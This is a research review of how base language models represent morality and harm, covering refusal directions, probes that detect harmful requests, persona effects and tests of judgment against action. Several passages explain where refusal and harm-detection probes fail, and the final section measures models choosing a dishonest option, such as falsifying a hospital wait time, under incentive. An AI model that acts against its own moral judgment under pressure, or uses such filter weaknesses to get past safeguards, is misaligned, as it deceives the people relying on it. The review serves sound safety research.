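A later study, Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, follows the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 from pretraining through post-training. It builds one difference-of-means direction, between moral and neutral text, from each of three sources: the paired Moral Stories, a set of fables, and the commonsense scenarios in ETHICS. Together, the three directions span a three-dimensional moral subspace, which Reblitz-Richardson compared across 25 training states. The cosines with its form at the end of pretraining were as follows:

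| Training state | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, step 1,000 | 0.869 |
| End of pretraining | 0.999 |
| After supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations | 0.757 |
| After training on preferred and rejected responses | 0.757 |
| During reinforcement learning | 0.757–0.759 |

A cosine of 0.757 is an angle of about 40 degrees, far smaller than the angle between unrelated directions, so most of the moral structure evidently came from pretraining. But about 43% of the moral direction's squared length (1 − 0.757²) now lies outside its original direction, and nearly all of this change happened during supervised fine-tuning. The change may have little to do with morality, because training a model to answer as an assistant could also turn the directions for tense or topic. Measuring those directions in the same way would show whether the change is specific to morality.

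A checkpoint from the end of pretraining is bound to resemble the final base model, so the rise to 0.999 is less informative than the value at step 1,000. However, it isn't clear how early that step was. OLMo-3's pretraining has three stages, and the study's refusal measurements cover 13 checkpoints from the third. If step 1,000 also belongs to that stage, most of pretraining was already over, and the figures show how the moral subspace settled rather than how it first formed.

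A probe for moral content scored 100% at all 25 states, so its score could not rise even if the representation became much richer. Post-training could also damage the representation without lowering the score, as long as the moral and neutral texts remained separable.

### A separate direction for refusal

Reblitz-Richardson also looked for the origin of OLMo-3's refusals. The refusal direction in the post-trained model is the difference between its mean activations on requests it refuses and requests it answers, measured just before the reply. The difference between the base model's activations on harmful and harmless requests is a possible precursor of that direction. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.155 (95% interval 0.147 to 0.162).

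The precursor is only weakly related to the eventual refusal direction, but the relationship is probably real. For random directions of similar spread, 95% of the cosines were below 0.070. Noise in the estimates doesn't explain the low cosine, because repeating the measurement on different halves of the prompts gave nearly identical directions. Over the 13 checkpoints from the third stage, the precursor settled into its final form. Its cosine with the eventual refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over the same checkpoints, so later pretraining was not gradually building the refusal mechanism that post-training would use.

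The paper contrasts refusal's cosine of 0.155 with the moral subspace's 0.999. This exaggerates the difference, because the 0.999 comes from comparing the base model with itself at nearly the same point in training. The better comparison is with 0.757, the moral subspace's figure across post-training. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Reblitz-Richardson measured moral content across the words of each text but refusal at a formatting token that precedes an assistant's answer, and OLMo-3's developers had kept such tokens out of the midtraining data. Some of the low refusal cosine may therefore reflect an unfamiliar format, though this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

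Du, Li and colleagues (2025) independently found a similar split in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, which compared base and post-trained versions of several other open models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal directions before and after post-training had very low cosine similarity, while the directions separating true from false statements were highly similar. When tested on the instruction-tuned model, a truth probe trained on the base model scored within 4 percentage points of one trained on the tuned model.

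The base model's refusal direction still had some effect after fine-tuning. When Du and colleagues added it to the activations for harmless requests, a version trained only on demonstrations refused 85% of them, compared with 1% without it. The fully post-trained version refused only 8%. Post-training apparently built refusal on something already in the base model, but the base direction had lost most of its influence by the end. The study measured truth rather than morality, so it supports the refusal result more directly than the moral subspace result.

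### Refusal and the harm signal

The moral subspace could survive post-training without having much influence on refusals. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson used pairs of similar requests, such as asking for help to embezzle an employer's funds or to manage them honestly. The experiment replaced activations from one request with those from the other and measured how far two internal scores moved, one for refusal and one for moral judgment. It then repeated the swap using only some of the dimensions that distinguish moral from neutral text:

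share of effect = change from swapping *k* moral dimensions / change from swapping everything

| Moral dimensions swapped | Share of effect on judgment | Share of effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Adding moral dimensions beyond the third increased the effect on judgment but not on refusal. Swapping a single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, slightly more than all 16 moral dimensions did. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusals depend mainly on a narrow signal that a request is harmful, and little on the broader moral information behind its judgments. This fits the available-concepts reading, though refusing requests is only a small part of acting well.

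The evidence for the difference is suggestive but not strong. With 42 pairs of requests, the estimated gap between judgment and refusal was 0.21 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.39), and Reblitz-Richardson calculates that resolving it would take about 140 pairs. The gap also depends on the layer. The shares were much closer at layer 12 than at layer 16, at 0.53 for judgment and 0.43 for refusal. Both scores are internal measurements, not counts of what the model did. On a separate set of requests with increasingly harmful intentions, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the worst ones.

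The full causal test covers only OLMo-3, and Llama-3.1-8B gave a different result. In a comparable swap at layer 12, moral dimensions reproduced 0.85 of the effect on Llama's refusal score and 0.79 of the effect on its judgment score. Harm alone reproduced 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Llama's refusals therefore seem to draw on broad moral content. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the only evidence linking refusal to harm is a correlation between directions. We shouldn't assume that post-training generally makes refusal depend on a narrow harm signal, since developers may have trained these models to refuse in quite different ways.

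### Evidence from other teams

All three checkpoint studies of moral representations have the same author. They use English text and follow open models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Other teams have replicated some of the general findings, but not the order of emergence or the path of the moral subspace. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* found moral distinctions in base models from several developers, which supports the claim that they predate post-training. It compared base models only with their instruction-tuned versions, so it can't show when during pretraining the distinctions formed.

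*Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024), an older checkpoint study, found a similar early rise for related concepts. It trained probes at 360 pretraining checkpoints, using five datasets whose topics include toxic language and stereotypes. The probes' accuracy rose at first and then fluctuated for the rest of pretraining.

The closest parallel is *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, in which Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B for directions associated with evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous characters. To find the evil direction, they had the model continue stories about either a character who means to cause harm or a harmless one, and compared the activations. In one story, the character finds a neighbour's wallet.

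Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though the direction for humour developed much later than the one for evil. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with their final form, far below the moral subspace's 0.869 at step 1,000. The methods differ, but this gap is another reason to suspect that step 1,000 was not near the start of pretraining. The early directions could still make the fully post-trained model express the same traits. Results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus-8B.

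Post-training mostly changed how strongly these directions affected the model's answers. Supervised fine-tuning reduced impoliteness but not evil or sycophancy, which fell only once training used preferred and rejected responses. In the moral study of OLMo-3, the moral subspace barely moved during that stage. A model's behaviour can therefore change considerably while its moral representation appears stable.

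## Recognising harmful content before safety training

Recognising harm can mean noticing that a text is hateful, that a request would help somebody do damage, or that one reply to a request is less harmful than another. A base model could do well on one of these tasks and badly on another, because they require different knowledge. A historian who quotes a Nazi leaflet repeats hateful text for a harmless purpose. A customer who politely asks how to trick a cashier into giving her too much change uses no hateful words, but an accurate answer would help her steal. Two replies to her may both discuss the trick, though only the more harmful one explains how to do it.

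### Hateful text

In the simplest test, researchers show a base model a passage, ask whether it contains, say, a threat, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no". They call this self-diagnosis because they introduced it to test whether language models recognise problems in the kind of text they produce. Pretrained models can recognise such problems to some extent. The test uses no labelled examples and leaves the weights unchanged, so a model that passes must have learned roughly what "threat" means in pretraining.

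Self-diagnosis, like other yes-or-no questions, can mislead because a model may favour "yes" regardless of the text. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.10 after a threatening letter, then 0.15 and 0.05 after a thank-you note. The odds of "yes" are three to one both times, so the answers do not show that the model can tell the two letters apart.

The labels can also be unreliable. When they come from an automatic toxicity classifier, a base model's accuracy measures its agreement with that classifier, including the classifier's mistakes. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) point out in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that human annotators can also disagree a lot about toxicity, and that the labels can be biased when it comes to certain minorities.

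PaLM's results with 80 labels are better evidence that base models recognise more than swear words. Hate that depends on irony or insinuation is probably harder to recognise. *SMARTER* (2025) sorts implicit hate into six types, including irony, stereotypes and white grievance. Given 16 examples of each type, the post-trained GPT-5-chat scored between 0.29 and 0.51 out of 1, depending on the examples. Naming the type of hate is harder than noticing it, so these scores don't show that the model missed the hate. But if a much stronger post-trained model struggles to tell the types apart, we shouldn't assume that base models can do it easily.

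### The better of two replies

Askell and colleagues wrote about 200 short conversations, each with two possible replies from an assistant. About 50 tested helpfulness, 50 honesty and 50 harmlessness, and the rest tested other behaviour. The team tested seven base models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, using the frequency-corrected score so that replies that are probable after any request would have no advantage. A model chose correctly if the better reply had the higher score. Larger models did somewhat better, even without any instructions. When the team put 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each test, accuracy rose further and improved more with size. None of the 14 showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the larger models still got better at the harmlessness pairs. The examples can't have taught them which requests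 to refuse, so the models presumably learned this in pretraining. They are also unlikely to have learned it from popular chatbots' refusals, since the study predates ChatGPT.

This test measures which reply the request makes more probable, not which reply the model judges less harmful, so the scores reflect both knowledge of harm and expectations about how an assistant talks. The models did best on the honesty pairs, although they made things up when people used them as assistants. With about 50 pairs in each category, a score near chance has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so small differences between categories mean little.

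In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used multiple-choice questions to test whether models could identify the better of two replies. They added 217 harder pairs to an existing set, mostly to test harmlessness in subtle cases. In some, the worse reply was evasive and the better one was both harmless and helpful, so a model could not succeed by always preferring a refusal. Pretrained models improved with size, and writing out their reasoning before answering helped the larger ones considerably. They still did worse than preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, though the trend suggested that base models with more than 52 billion parameters would be competitive. The paper also reports accuracy of "well over 90%" on the original pairs, but it doesn't attribute that figure to base models.

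Another test by Bai and colleagues is harder to pass just by recognising a sinister topic. It uses 254 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke an assistant into bad behaviour. The assistant behaved harmfully in half of them and ethically in the other half. The person's side was usually harmful in both halves, so the models had to judge the assistant's conduct. They could do this without training on the task, and did much better when they were shown solved examples or wrote out their reasoning. But the set contained only conversations that two people had both rated at the same extreme of a five-point scale, which leaves out the hard cases. The models could also have got some answers right by spotting stock phrases of refusal.

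Not every base model does well on such pairs. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) tested a Mistral base model on 66 of them, and the model chose the better reply in 34, about what guessing would give. On harmlessness it got 14 of 25 right (56%), but with so few pairs the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35 to 76%.

The study then fine-tuned copies of the model on small sets of examples. A copy trained only on honesty, with at most 61 examples, got all 25 harmlessness pairs right. Examples about honesty are very unlikely to have taught it which replies are harmful. Most likely, the base model already had the relevant knowledge and only needed to learn the task. Alternatively, the better replies may have shared a superficial feature, such as length or position, that the model learned to pick out.

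*FinGPT* (2023) reports a clearer failure. Its team translated the original pairs into Finnish and tested base models with up to 176 billion parameters. The models did better than chance only on the miscellaneous pairs. They did especially badly on helpfulness, and the differences between model sizes were not significant. The team attributes this to the models' lack of training in following instructions or holding a conversation. The scoring may also have mattered, since Askell and colleagues found that the choice of formula made a significant difference on these pairs. Because the pairs were translations, the results are weak evidence of whether the models knew what people in Finland in particular consider harmful.

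### Harmful requests and alarming words

*How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that simple classifiers trained on base models' activations separated malicious from ordinary questions with more than 95% accuracy, about as well as classifiers trained on chat models' activations. However, the malicious questions came from published test sets, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the ordinary ones, so the two groups differed in topic, vocabulary and style as well as in harmfulness.

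Classifiers can separate questions like these without a language model. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained classifiers that used only the words or letter sequences in a request. On a broad contrast between harmful and harmless requests, they ranked a harmful request above a harmless one about 98% of the time (AUC 0.976 to 0.987). The harmful requests came from AdvBench, which was also one of Zhou and colleagues' sources.

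Classifiers trained on activations can rely on similar cues. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained classifiers on activations from Gemma-3-4b-it, a post-trained model, which recognised about 99% of malicious requests. When the team removed the harmful content but kept the phrasing, the classifiers still labelled 75 to 92% of the harmless versions as malicious.

A more recent study of base models, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), controls for alarming words by using XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts with much the same vocabulary. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups by type and tested each probe on a group left out of its training, so the probe couldn't succeed just by learning how people use "kill"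 in that group.

Tsatsos also trained each probe on all of XSTest and tested it on OR-Bench, where the harmless prompts are ones that sound harmful. The results were as follows:

| Base model | AUC, XSTest | AUC, OR-Bench | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
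| Text only, no language model | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

The XSTest column is good evidence that base models represent more than the presence of alarming words. The text-only classifier is a fairly weak baseline because it ignores similarities in meaning, but a network that distinguishes targets that can be hurt from those that can't already represents something relevant to harm. Post-training added little, since probes trained on the instruction-tuned versions of the same four models had AUCs only 0.02 to 0.05 higher.

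On OR-Bench, the advantage over text alone shrank to 0.03 for Llama and 0.06 for one of the Qwen models. The probes caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts. They flagged at most 3% of everyday instructions, so most of their false alarms came from harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels, because OR-Bench takes its labels from a moderation process rather than an independent judgment of harm.

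The cut-off between safe and unsafe didn't work across datasets either. When Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, it caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. So a high AUC on one dataset is a poor guide to how many harmful requests the probe will catch on another.

### Harmless requests on the same topic

XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts often share an alarming word but use it in different senses. Two requests are harder to tell apart when both are really about malware, but one comes from somebody who wants to spread it and the other from somebody investigating an attack. Schwarz used language models to draft 450 pairs of this kind, then reviewed each by hand to check that both requests had the same topic and that only one asked for harmful help.

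The five models Schwarz tested were all instruction-tuned, and two of them had also had their refusal behaviour modified, so the results are only a comparison for base models. Schwarz trained probes on the broad contrast between AdvBench and ordinary instructions, then applied them unchanged to the main set of 70 pairs:

| Classifier | AUC, broad contrast | AUC, 70 pairs | Harmful requests caught | Harmless partners flagged |
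|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on activations | 0.996–0.999 | 0.70–0.86 | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| Words or letters only | 0.976–0.987 | 0.54–0.57 | 73–79% | 66–80% |

The probes did considerably better than the text-only classifiers on the pairs, so they used more than vocabulary. They also gave the harmful request the higher score in 83 to 93% of pairs. But a probe can order nearly every pair correctly and still be a poor filter if the topic affects its scores more than the harm does. Suppose a request to spread malware scores 9 and a request to investigate it scores 8, while a request to forge a prescription scores 5 and a request to spot a forged one scores 4. Any cut-off low enough to block the forgery request also blocks the malware investigation.

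Other kinds of probe trained on the same broad data made the opposite error. They flagged no more than 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20 to 67% of the harmful ones.

Ambiguous wording explains little of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a post-trained model, read each of the 900 requests separately and agreed with Schwarz's labels 94% of the time, so the text usually contains enough information for a capable reader. The activations of smaller models seem to contain much of this information too. For three of the five models, Schwarz fitted new directions to about 3,000 other labelled requests covering many kinds of harmful and harmless content, and corrected for ordinary variation in the activations. These directions reached an AUC of at least 0.94 on the 70 pairs, none of which were used to fit them. With cut-offs set on separate requests, they flagged 87 to 97% of the harmful requests and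 13 to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other 380 pairs, they flagged smaller shares of both, 56 to 91% of the harmful requests and 5 to 14% of the harmless ones.

When Schwarz trained classifiers on the pairs themselves, the AUC rose to 0.98 or more. But classifiers that used only words or letters reached about 0.95 after the same training, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks. Evidently the harmful and harmless halves still differed in their typical wording, even though a person had matched them by topic.

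Base models would probably show a similar pattern, since Tsatsos found that probes trained on a base model worked about as well on its instruction-tuned version. But base models could do worse than Schwarz's models. Developers want assistants to help with legitimate work on dangerous subjects, so post-training may sharpen the distinction that these pairs test.

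## How the implied author changes the moral answer

How a base model judges a customer who was given too much change and kept it depends on who seems to be writing about her. The model is likely to predict the word "wrong" if the text reads like a parish newsletter, and much less likely to if it reads like a forum where people swap tips for getting free groceries. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting both kinds of text, so it doesn't tie the model to one speaker in the way that a chat model is tied to its assistant character.

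### Averaging over possible authors

When a prompt leaves the author unclear, the best prediction is an average over the people who might have written it, weighted by how well each of them fits the prompt:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(author *a* | prompt) × p(answer | author *a*, prompt)

Suppose there are only two kinds of author, strict and lenient. To use invented numbers, strict authors call the customer's conduct "wrong" with probability 0.9, and lenient authors do so with probability 0.2. If the prompt leads the model to give them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the model's probability of "wrong" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If a cue changes the weights to 0.1 and 0.9, the probability falls to 0.27, although the customer's conduct and each kind of author's probability of calling it "wrong" are the same as before.

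Bayes' rule determines how far a cue shifts the weights:

p(author | prompt) ∝ p(author) × p(prompt | author)

In the example, the odds start at 7 to 3 in favour of a strict author and end at 9 to 1 against, so lenient authors must be 21 times as likely as strict ones to write the cue. A single piece of slang could be enough if it is common in shoplifters' writing and very rare in parish newsletters.

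A mixture of authors also behaves differently from one author who is 69% sure, because each verdict a base model writes is evidence about the author of the next one. Suppose the model judges two similar cases in a row, and each author's answers to them are independent. If the first answer is "wrong", the weight on strict authors rises from 0.70 to 0.91, and the probability of "wrong" for the second case rises from 0.69 to 0.84, whereas with a single author it would stay at 0.69.

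The formula describes ideal predictions, but a network might approximate them without representing authors. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) similarly assumes that each document has a hidden context that sets its next-word probabilities, but mentions long-range links between words as an alternative.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of claims, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles that did not identify their authors. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's activations with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one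 type, it wrote that type's claims 89% of the time. Andreas concludes that the network as a whole held no coherent belief about the invented world, although it could imitate authors who did.

Real authors are much less tidy, but Andreas also describes a network that other researchers trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and setting that unit's value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

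### Liberal and conservative reasons

The simplest way to change the implied author is to name one. In *Moral Mimicry*, Simmons (2022) asked models to justify moral verdicts as a liberal or as a conservative. Studies of Americans have found that liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw more evenly on all five moral foundations. Simmons tested whether the models' reasons differed in the same way.

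Each prompt combined a scenario, a political identity and a verdict to defend. With 3,000 scenarios from Moral Stories and ETHICS, two identities and two verdicts, there were 12,000 prompts. Simmons then used three dictionaries of moral vocabulary to count the words associated with each foundation:

share of a foundation = its words / words for all five foundations

effect size = share under the liberal prompt − share under the conservative prompt

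If three of the four moral words in a liberal justification are about care, compared with two of four in the conservative one, the effect for care is 25 percentage points.

The main test covered OPT-30B, a base model from Meta, and three post-trained OpenAI models. It produced 60 average effects, one for each combination of five foundations, four models and three dictionaries. Forty-nine were in the expected direction, and the other 11 were smaller than one percentage point. The 60 results are not independent, because the shares add up to 100% and the dictionaries overlap. But because OPT-30B is a base model, its results are good evidence that pretraining links political identities with different moral vocabularies.

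The prompt supplied the verdict, so the experiment shows how an implied author changes the reasons a model gives, but not whether it changes the model's judgment. Counting words also can't distinguish a fair imitation of conservatives from a crude one. Simmons tested the direction of the differences but did not compare their size with the size of differences between real liberals and conservatives.

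The evidence that larger models are better mimics is weak. Among five OPT models with 350 million to 30 billion parameters, the correlation between size and strength of effect was 0.69, but with so few models, one that strong would arise by chance about one time in five. The 13-billion-parameter model also had smaller effects for care and fairness than the 6.7-billion one. Among four GPT-3 models, the correlation was 0.23. It rose to 0.84 when Simmons added text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, but these two are no larger than the biggest GPT-3 model, so their stronger effects must have another cause, such as further post-training or the code in their pretraining data.

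### Questionnaires and a conservative caricature

*Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) compares models' answers with those of political groups. The models answered a 30-item questionnaire that scores each moral foundation from 0 to 5, with or without a sentence such as "You are politically liberal" in the prompt.

None of the models in the study is clearly a base model. The PaLM version had been fine-tuned on tasks phrased as instructions, and the paper doesn't specify which versions of Curie and Babbage it used. Most of the results concern "DaVinci2", which an appendix lists as davinci-002. OpenAI uses that name for a base model, but the study pairs it with a "davinci-003" trained on human feedback, so DaVinci2 is almost certainly the post-trained text-davinci-002.

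The team added up the differences between this model's five scores and the average scores of American-run online studies' anonymous participants, grouped by their politics. Smaller numbers mean closer agreement:

| Prompt | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No political identity | 4.03 | 1.48 | 1.23 |
| Liberal | 2.53 | 1.92 | 2.64 |
| Moderate | 3.37 | 1.48 | 1.77 |
| Conservative | 6.03 | 3.48 | 2.44 |

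The liberal prompt moved the model closer to liberals, though it remained closer to moderates than to liberals. The conservative prompt doubled its distance from conservatives, mainly because the model put much less weight on fairness than real conservatives do. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that it had learned a caricature of conservatism. In a simulated appeal for Save the Children, the conservative prompt also made the model refuse to donate in 7 of 10 runs, although the study cites evidence that American conservatives give more to charity than liberals.

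The mixture account would predict a caricature if much of the text that mentions conservatives comes from their opponents. The word "conservative" would then give more weight to people who write *about* conservatives, as well as to conservatives themselves.

Without a political prompt, the model's answers were closest to those of conservatives, but this doesn't necessarily mean it had conservative values. Conservatives weight the five foundations fairly evenly, so a model that hardly distinguishes between the questions will resemble them. The prompts may have encouraged such uniform answers, since each contained a sample item, such as "The sky is blue", with an arbitrary rating of its moral relevance.

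### Survey respondents with life stories

A fuller description of the speaker should leave less room for stereotypes. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 short first-person profiles of real survey participants, including their politics, race, gender, age and income. They describe the original 2020 model, so they probably used the base version.

Their method, silicon sampling, separates two parts of the average:

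p(vote) = Σ p(vote | profile) × p(profile)

Without a profile, a model relies on the mix of people in its training text, which doesn't match any electorate. Researchers can replace that mix with profiles from a representative survey. This corrects the mix, but it doesn't help if the model is wrong about how people with a given profile vote.

In one test, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Writing as a conservative "strong Republican", it described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. Evaluators thought a person had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists and 61.7% of the lists people had actually written. The match is impressive, but a model with a crude picture of each party could do well, because the task was to produce stereotypes and people's own lists contain plenty of them.

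In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) used longer profiles. They asked base models to continue "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 life stories. They then estimated each narrator's demographics and matched the narrators to real participants in three Pew surveys. Finally, they had Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x22B answer survey questions after each story. One question was whether declining membership of organised religion is good or bad for society.

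The team compared answers using Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move between answers, and how far, to make two distributions match. With the best matching method, Llama's distances from the human answers on the three surveys were 0.23, 0.31 and 0.29. Two random halves of the human sample differed by 0.06 to 0.09, so the model's error was three to four times what sampling noise would produce. Life stories did slightly better than short biographies for Llama but worse for Mixtral on two of the three surveys. Llama also matched people under 50 (0.20) better than people over 65 (0.30).

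In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) lengthened the stories into interviews about five times as long on average. They used a post-trained model to reject answers that contradicted earlier ones or drifted into irrelevant text. They wanted the base model to answer as a group's members would, rather than as outsiders imagine they would.

One survey asked Democrats and Republicans how moral, intelligent, hard-working and open-minded each party's members were. The "hostility gap", which is the difference between how a party's own members and its opponents rate it, was about 1.6 for human respondents in both parties. Five base models produced gaps of 0.05 to 0.69 when prompted with short demographic profiles. Prompting them with interviews instead raised the gaps to between 0.70 and 1.32, still smaller than those of real partisans.

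The same models could exaggerate on another question. People tend to overestimate how extreme the other party's opinions are, by 1.18 points on the study's measure for Republicans. Qwen2-72B gave 4.45 with a short profile and 2.72 with interviews. Llama-3.1-70B gave −0.77 with short profiles, which is the wrong direction, and 1.01 with interviews. A persona that works well for one moral attitude can therefore work badly for another, even in the same model.

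The post-trained GPT-4o made a different error. Its hostility gaps were fairly close to the human ones, but its simulated partisans agreed with one another too much, so its gaps were more than 50% larger than people's relative to the spread of answers. Kang and colleagues used a different prompting method for GPT-4o, so the comparison doesn't show that post-training caused the uniformity.

### Genre, register and venue

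A persona prompt states who is speaking, but in most text readers have to infer this from the genre, the vocabulary or the place of publication. These cues matter for evaluating base models because even a prompt that never mentions a persona has to be written in some style. Moon and colleagues kept their opening question simple because they believed academic language would favour narrators with more education.

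Few experiments seem to change only such cues and measure a base model's moral verdicts. Some evidence comes from Ramezani and Xu, who found that GPT-2 matched national moral attitudes much less well when they changed "In [country]" to "People in [country] believe". The new wording may have suggested a different kind of document, but it also changed the question.

In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) used base models to simulate partisans dividing money between themselves and a member of their own or the opposing party. To separate the effects of participants, instructions and dates, the researchers combined these from two human studies in all eight possible ways. They then measured the partisan gap, which is how much more the simulated partisans gave to their own side. On average, changing the stated year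 from 2014 to 2019 raised the gap from 1.27 to 1.67, and using the later study's instructions raised it from 0.88 to 2.06.

The year is an indirect cue, since it doesn't describe anybody's opinions. The instructions are harder to interpret because the later ones ended with a reminder of the other player's party, which might affect real participants too. Adding the year also didn't always help. In simulations of the 2014 study that didn't filter out inconsistent responses, it reduced the gap from 0.33 to 0.14, further from the human figure of 0.67.

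Vocabulary can have a similar effect. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), changing only the contested terms in a political question reversed the side taken by open-weight models in 16.9% of matched comparisons and by closed models in 4.2%. It isn't clear that any were base models, and the explanation could differ for chat models. Loaded terms give a chat model evidence about the *user*, and it may shift its answer toward the user's views. A base model instead treats the terms as evidence about whoever is writing the whole document, including the answer.

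Researchers could test this directly by placing the story about the extra change in a parish newsletter, a crime novel, a law exam and a thread on saving money, then comparing the log-odds of "wrong" and "okay". They would need to check what "wrong" means in each setting, because on a law exam it may mean "illegal". They could also test whether a cue shifts verdicts on unrelated subjects as they would expect from that author. If the cue affects only the story about money, the model may be relying on a local association between words rather than inferring an author.

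### Many moralities or one default

Persona experiments suggest that a base model has learned many moralities without holding any of them. Argyle and colleagues similarly describe GPT-3 as having many biases instead of one. But the mixture formula can fit almost any pattern of answers if we are free to invent the authors, so varied answers alone don't show that a model has learned whole moral outlooks, which requires learning which opinions go together.

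The life-story experiments suggest that base models can simulate people with recognisable opinions, but only partly reproduce how real people's opinions go together. Moon and colleagues compared the correlations between simulated people's answers with those between real people's answers. For Llama with the best of the matching methods, the distance between the two sets of correlations was 0.77 to 1.07, compared with 0.33 to 0.42 between two halves of the human sample.

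The alternative view is that the model's average answer when nobody specifies an author is a moral default. Some authors have more weight in the training text than others, and this affects the answers people get when they use the model without a persona. Abdulhai and colleagues also found some stability when they put 50 random passages of dialogue from books before the questionnaire. Scores for fairness and loyalty changed little, though those for care and authority varied more. However, these models were probably all post-trained, and a passage of dialogue from a novel is weak evidence about who is filling in a questionnaire several lines later.

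Default answers from current chat models can't settle the matter for base models. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave a similar questionnaire to 15 post-trained models. Without a persona, the models averaged 4.1 for care and 4.4 for fairness, but only 2.0 to 2.6 for the other foundations. These scores are closer to the typical liberal pattern than DaVinci2's flatter scores are, and post-training may have produced that pattern.

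Costa and colleagues also measured how far 100 personas moved each model's answers. The most changeable model moved only 1.6 times as much as the least changeable, and they infer that pretraining mainly determines how far personas can move a model. The inference is plausible but weak, because they tested no base models and similar post-training could also explain why the models differed so little. Model family accounted for 54% of the variation in their sample, but with only 15 models this was not statistically significant.

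A base model has a default in the sense that any prompt produces some average. But no prompt is neutral, because even a bare questionnaire suggests a certain kind of document and respondent. The average also may not match anyone's opinion. In the invented example, the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.69, while each implied author gives it either 0.9 or 0.2. A model can therefore match the average human rater without having a settled view.

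How much the implied author matters depends on the act. If every plausible author condemns torturing a child for fun, changing the probability of each author hardly changes the answer, so the model's default answer is firm. It is much less firm on divorce, eating meat or obeying an unjust order, where a few words about the speaker can change the answer.

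## Whether moral judgment governs what a model does

A base model can predict that people would condemn a customer for keeping extra change, and still continue her story with her keeping it. To test whether a model's moral judgment affects its choices, researchers can present the same situation in two separate prompts. One asks which option is right for the person involved, and the other puts the model in that person's place and asks which option it takes. If the model takes an option it judged wrong, it had the relevant knowledge, but that knowledge did not control its choice. The scenario usually needs an incentive to do wrong, because without one the right option is often also the easy one.

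### Judging and acting under pressure

Reblitz-Richardson used this design in *Principled Under Pressure*, with 248 main scenarios written by two language models. In one, Dana works in a hospital office. The average emergency-room wait was 38 minutes, but the hospital gets a bonus if the average is below 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. Dana can enter 38, adjust some hours that were filled in by hand and enter 29, or ask for an extension. Each scenario has a twin that replaces the incentive with mundane details. The twins matter because writing "you" instead of "Dana" can change a model's answers even when nothing is at stake.

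If A is the probability of the wrong option when the model acts, and J is its probability when the model judges, then

excess = (A − J) with the incentive − (A − J) without it

For the base version of OLMo-3, A exceeded J by 0.041 with the incentive and by 0.024 without it, so the incentive added 0.017 to the gap. The results for all the models with a public base version were as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

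| Pretrained weights | Base model, plain text | Post-trained model, chat format |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.017 (0.012 to 0.022) | 0.018 (0.008 to 0.029) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 (−0.003 to 0.003) | Meta's version: 0.028 (0.020 to 0.036) |
| | | Tulu 3: 0.001 (−0.007 to 0.010) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.011 (0.007 to 0.016) | −0.008 (−0.023 to 0.009) |

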